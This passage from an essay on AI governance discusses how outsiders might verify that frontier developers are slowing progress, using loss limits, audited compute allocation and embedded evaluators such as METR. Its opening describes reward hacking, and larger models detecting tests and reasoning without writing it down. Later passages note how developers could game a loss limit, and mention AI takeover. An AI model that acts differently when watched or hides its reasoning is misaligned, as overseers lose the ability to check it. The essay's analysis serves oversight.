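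Kaplan also worried that developers under a loss limit might rely more on reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores or pursue goals nobody intended. He cited Anthropic's automated tests for misaligned behavior, in which lower scores are better. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and Fable 5.2 scored 2.67, so scores improved as the pretrained models got larger. This is only modest evidence because, as Kaplan acknowledged, larger models are also better at detecting when they are being tested. He also conceded that larger models can do more reasoning without writing it down, which supports Pachocki's concern about monitoring.

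Any fixed target also gives developers a reason to game it. A developer near a loss limit would want its model to look worse than it is, the opposite of the incentive on an ordinary benchmark. Since OpenAI's test consists of code, a developer could raise its model's measured loss by training on less code of that kind, while still improving the model at everything else. Outside testers could make this harder by using several kinds of text and keeping them secret.

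A common limit also requires figures that are comparable between developers. *Perplexity of a probability distribution* notes that changing the size of a model's vocabulary changes its perplexity. Testers can correct for this by dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens. Differences in training data are harder to correct for, because a model does well on text that resembles what it learned from. For this reason, Patel and Han (2026) compared benchmarks instead of losses in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. In their small-scale experiments, better data accounted for a 12-fold gain in efficiency between 2019 and 2025, and better models for a 3.7-fold gain. If that holds at the frontier, most of the progress comes from changes in data, which also make losses hard to compare.

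HeadTopics reported that Microsoft tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's dataset and got a loss of 0.819, close to that of the pretrained model behind GPT-5.6 Sol. So developers can run the same test on each other's text, but Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, cautioned that the scores are not directly comparable. OpenAI's models may have an advantage on OpenAI's code, for example because they trained on other code by the same programmers.

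Comparability between companies matters much less for detecting a slowdown at one of them. As Mowshowitz argued, the change in loss between a developer's own models matters most at first. If the developer uses the same test and splits text the same way each time, outsiders can see whether its pretraining is improving more slowly, even if they don't know how it ranks against its rivals.

### Audited compute allocation

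A model's loss doesn't show how much effort its developer put into it. Romeo Dean and Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts about advanced AI, want developers to report how they divide their compute and let an auditor check the report. Their 2026 paper, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describes how this would work in four steps.

The developer first logs every job that runs on its chips, along with the chip type, the hours used and the person or account responsible. For research jobs, the log also identifies the code and data, and any AI agent that started the job. For customer sessions, it records whether the developer later trains on them.

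The developer then converts the hours into a common unit, such as H100 hours, and sorts the jobs into capability work and everything else. AI systems would do much of the sorting, and people the rest. Dean and Larsen count a job as capability work if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even if it also makes models safer. This rule is strict, but a looser one would let a developer relabel much of its ordinary research as safety work. The developer also estimates how many chips were idle, for instance because they were spares or had just arrived.

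Next, it publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with its methods, its likely error and any discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve. It also describes about 30 projects from outside capability work, chosen at random in proportion to the compute they used. If a tenth of that compute was really going to capability work, the chance that at least one of the 30 descriptions would come from a mislabeled project is

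1 − 0.9^30 ≈ 96%

If only 2% of it was mislabeled, the chance falls to about 45%, though the cumulative chance would rise over many reports. Readers would still have to recognize what the project really was.

Finally, an outside auditor verifies the report. Dean and Larsen want developers to publish it through a channel where false statements carry penalties. They suggest starting with the safety frameworks that California requires and moving to financial filings or a dedicated law. They expect this to improve the records even before an audit, because chief executives and boards facing penalties will want to check the figures themselves.

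Their example compares a developer before and after it starts pacing:

| Use of compute | Before | With pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Filters against misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The remaining 2% and 1% go to customer sessions that the developer later trains on. Dean and Larsen count these sessions as capability work, so the total share for capability work falls from 66% to 20%, much like the cut from 64% to 20% in the earlier example.

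Anthropic has already published one such figure. In the week of 13 to 20 July 2026, it used 6% of its research and development compute for safety work, such as alignment, interpretability and evaluation, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026). That is almost the same share as in the "before" column, where other research gets 4 of the 68 research points. The figure could serve as a baseline, since Anthropic measured it two months before Amodei called for pacing. But it is self-reported and covers only one week. A developer that has just finished a large training run may briefly have a high safety share without having changed its priorities, so observers should compare averages over several months.

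Dean and Larsen don't consider their basic method robust enough to verify a slowdown if a developer has strong reasons to cheat. Its main weakness is that the developer could misclassify compute or not report it. They think stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even under heavy pressure, but nobody has tested that figure on a real developer.

A 6% error matters more for some claims than for others. If the error is 6% of all compute, a developer that reports using 20% for capability work might be using 26%. That is still far below 66%, so an audit could confirm a large cut, but it couldn't confirm a cut from 66% to 62%. A developer that claims to be at a 15% limit might be using 21%, which is 40% more than it promised.

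In the blog version of the proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They use "intelligence explosion" to mean the point at which AI systems improve their successors so fast that progress runs away. They say they are not very confident in any detail of the plan, and that a year would probably not be enough to prevent AI from taking over. They want governments to use the time to agree on something more durable.

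A simple calculation gives a similar answer. Cutting the share from 66% to 15% reduces capability compute by a factor of 4.4. If the developer's total compute grows fourfold a year, capability compute returns to its old level after about 13 months, or about 16 months if the total triples each year. After the initial cut, capability compute grows as fast as the total, so a fixed cap on the share delays progress only once. A developer that wanted to stay slower would have to keep lowering the cap.

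The cap might delay capabilities by less than this, because researchers with fewer chips would drop their least promising experiments first. It could also delay them by more if AI agents do most of the research, since they need compute too. Loss and capability scores from the following year would help determine the length of the delay, but an audit wouldn't settle it.

### What outside evaluators have seen

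METR's assessment at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, is the best example so far of outsiders examining a developer's internal data. According to METR's summary, which appears in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR staff interviewed Anthropic employees and saw measurements of pretraining and reinforcement learning, the training compute in each area, test results for unreleased models and forecasts for future ones.

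Mowshowitz reported in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR estimated capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's contribution to the research was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported on NewsBreak that METR, with access to the compute data, could also confidently rule out growth in training compute as the reason. Outsiders could hardly have done this, since their estimates of Anthropic's training compute turned out to be far off.

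The assessment makes it very unlikely that Anthropic was already slowing down overall when Amodei published his first essay. It doesn't show that he was insincere, because Anthropic did not commit in September to slowing down on its own. The assessment ended in October, before the postponed pretraining run was originally due to start, so it can't show whether that delay had any effect.

METR cautioned that the acceleration might apply only to well-specified tasks, which a computer can grade, and not to messier work. It also said that Anthropic might have understated its earlier progress, which would exaggerate the change. METR's staff disagreed about some of the estimates.

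Anthropic's acceleration may have another explanation. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a forum thread still running in late 2026, nostalgebraist (2024) argued that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Anthropic may have reached the same stage later. Coding agents were too weak in 2024 to explain OpenAI's acceleration, so they may not be the main cause of Anthropic's either. If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic's acceleration was a one-time change, and anyone who expects further acceleration could later mistake steady progress for restraint.

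Readers can't check METR's reasoning, because Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public and removed much of the evidence METR found most informative, including the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions and to disclose that it had relied on redacted evidence, but it acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgment far more than was ideal.

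Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat reprinted, arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. Both reasons are plausible, and the second would apply even to a developer with no commercial interests. But a company could also give these reasons for removing embarrassing evidence, and readers couldn't tell the difference. A second evaluator could address this by reading the full report and stating whether the evidence supports its conclusions.

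The evaluators also need the companies' cooperation. METR doesn't accept payment for its work, but it discloses on its website that developers give it access to models and the tokens to run them. An evaluator could lose that access by publishing harsh findings, so it has a reason to word them carefully, whether or not METR has ever softened a report.

The permanent evaluators that Amodei proposed would solve part of this problem, because a developer that had promised ongoing access would find it awkward to send them away. McCandlish described METR's assessment as separate from that commitment. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI has also announced that it will allow at least some form of embedded evaluators. Permanent access would also help detect restraint, because an evaluator who is already there can record a developer's plans before the developer changes them.

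The White House accord of September 2026 commits its six signatories to much less. It has terms on controls, audits and board oversight, and Altman said it also commits the companies to develop standards and best practices for safety. He suggested that discussing perplexity could serve this purpose. But the milestones announced so far don't require a company to publish its losses or compute allocation, or to keep either within a limit.

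The accord could still be useful because it will bring outside auditors into all six companies. Checking compute logs would be a new task for them, but governments could add it faster than they could build an inspection system from scratch.

### From what changed to why

Suppose an evaluator can see the losses and capability scores of a developer's models, along with an accurate record of the developer's compute. The table shows what the data might look like in four situations.

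| What happens at the developer | Capability share of compute | Loss of new models | Capability scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| It shifts from pretraining to reinforcement learning | Unchanged | Levels off | Keep rising |
| It cuts research compute but finds much better methods | Falls | Keeps falling | Keep rising |
| It moves chips to customers because they pay more | Falls | Levels off | Rise more slowly |
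| It moves chips to customers in order to slow down | Falls | Levels off | Rise more slowly |

An evaluator with only one of the three measures could easily go wrong. Loss alone would make the shift to reinforcement learning look like a slowdown, and the compute record alone would not show the effect of better methods. All three together would show that compute had moved and progress had slowed, but not whether the developer wanted more revenue or more time for safety work.

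Dean and Larsen's example has this ambiguity. In it, capability work's share of compute falls by 46 points, and 32 of those points go to serving customers. If the company has customers waiting, about 70% of the compute taken from capability work would therefore earn money at once. The other 14 points are split equally between filters and other research. They are better evidence of restraint because they bring in little revenue, although a developer also needs filters to sell its models and avoid lawsuits.

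To learn the reason for a cut, evaluators would have to look at how the developer decided on it. A plan written beforehand might give the purpose, the intended size and the condition for ending the cut. Budget requests would show whether researchers had asked for chips and been refused. If the developer had forecast that the cut would raise profits, commercial interest could explain it. If it had forecast a loss and gone ahead, that would be strong evidence of restraint, particularly if it made the forecast before anyone expected an outsider to read it.

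Once evaluators read such documents routinely, executives will write them with evaluators in mind. Interviews have the same problem, and many employees own shares whose value depends on the answer. Evaluators can reduce this problem by comparing documents with actions. For example, they can easily check a memo's claim that the company will use spare chips for safety research against the compute log. A general claim that the company cares about safety is harder to check.

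METR was still at Anthropic on 26 October, when the company first disclosed its delayed training run. Its assessment covered whether progress had accelerated and how much AI had contributed, but not the delay. An evaluator with similar access could have asked when Anthropic had planned to start the run, whether the training data were ready, and what else the chips would be used for until January. If everything had been ready in November, a shortage or a technical problem could not explain the delay. The evaluator would then only have to determine whether Anthropic had waited to protect its property or to make its next model safer.
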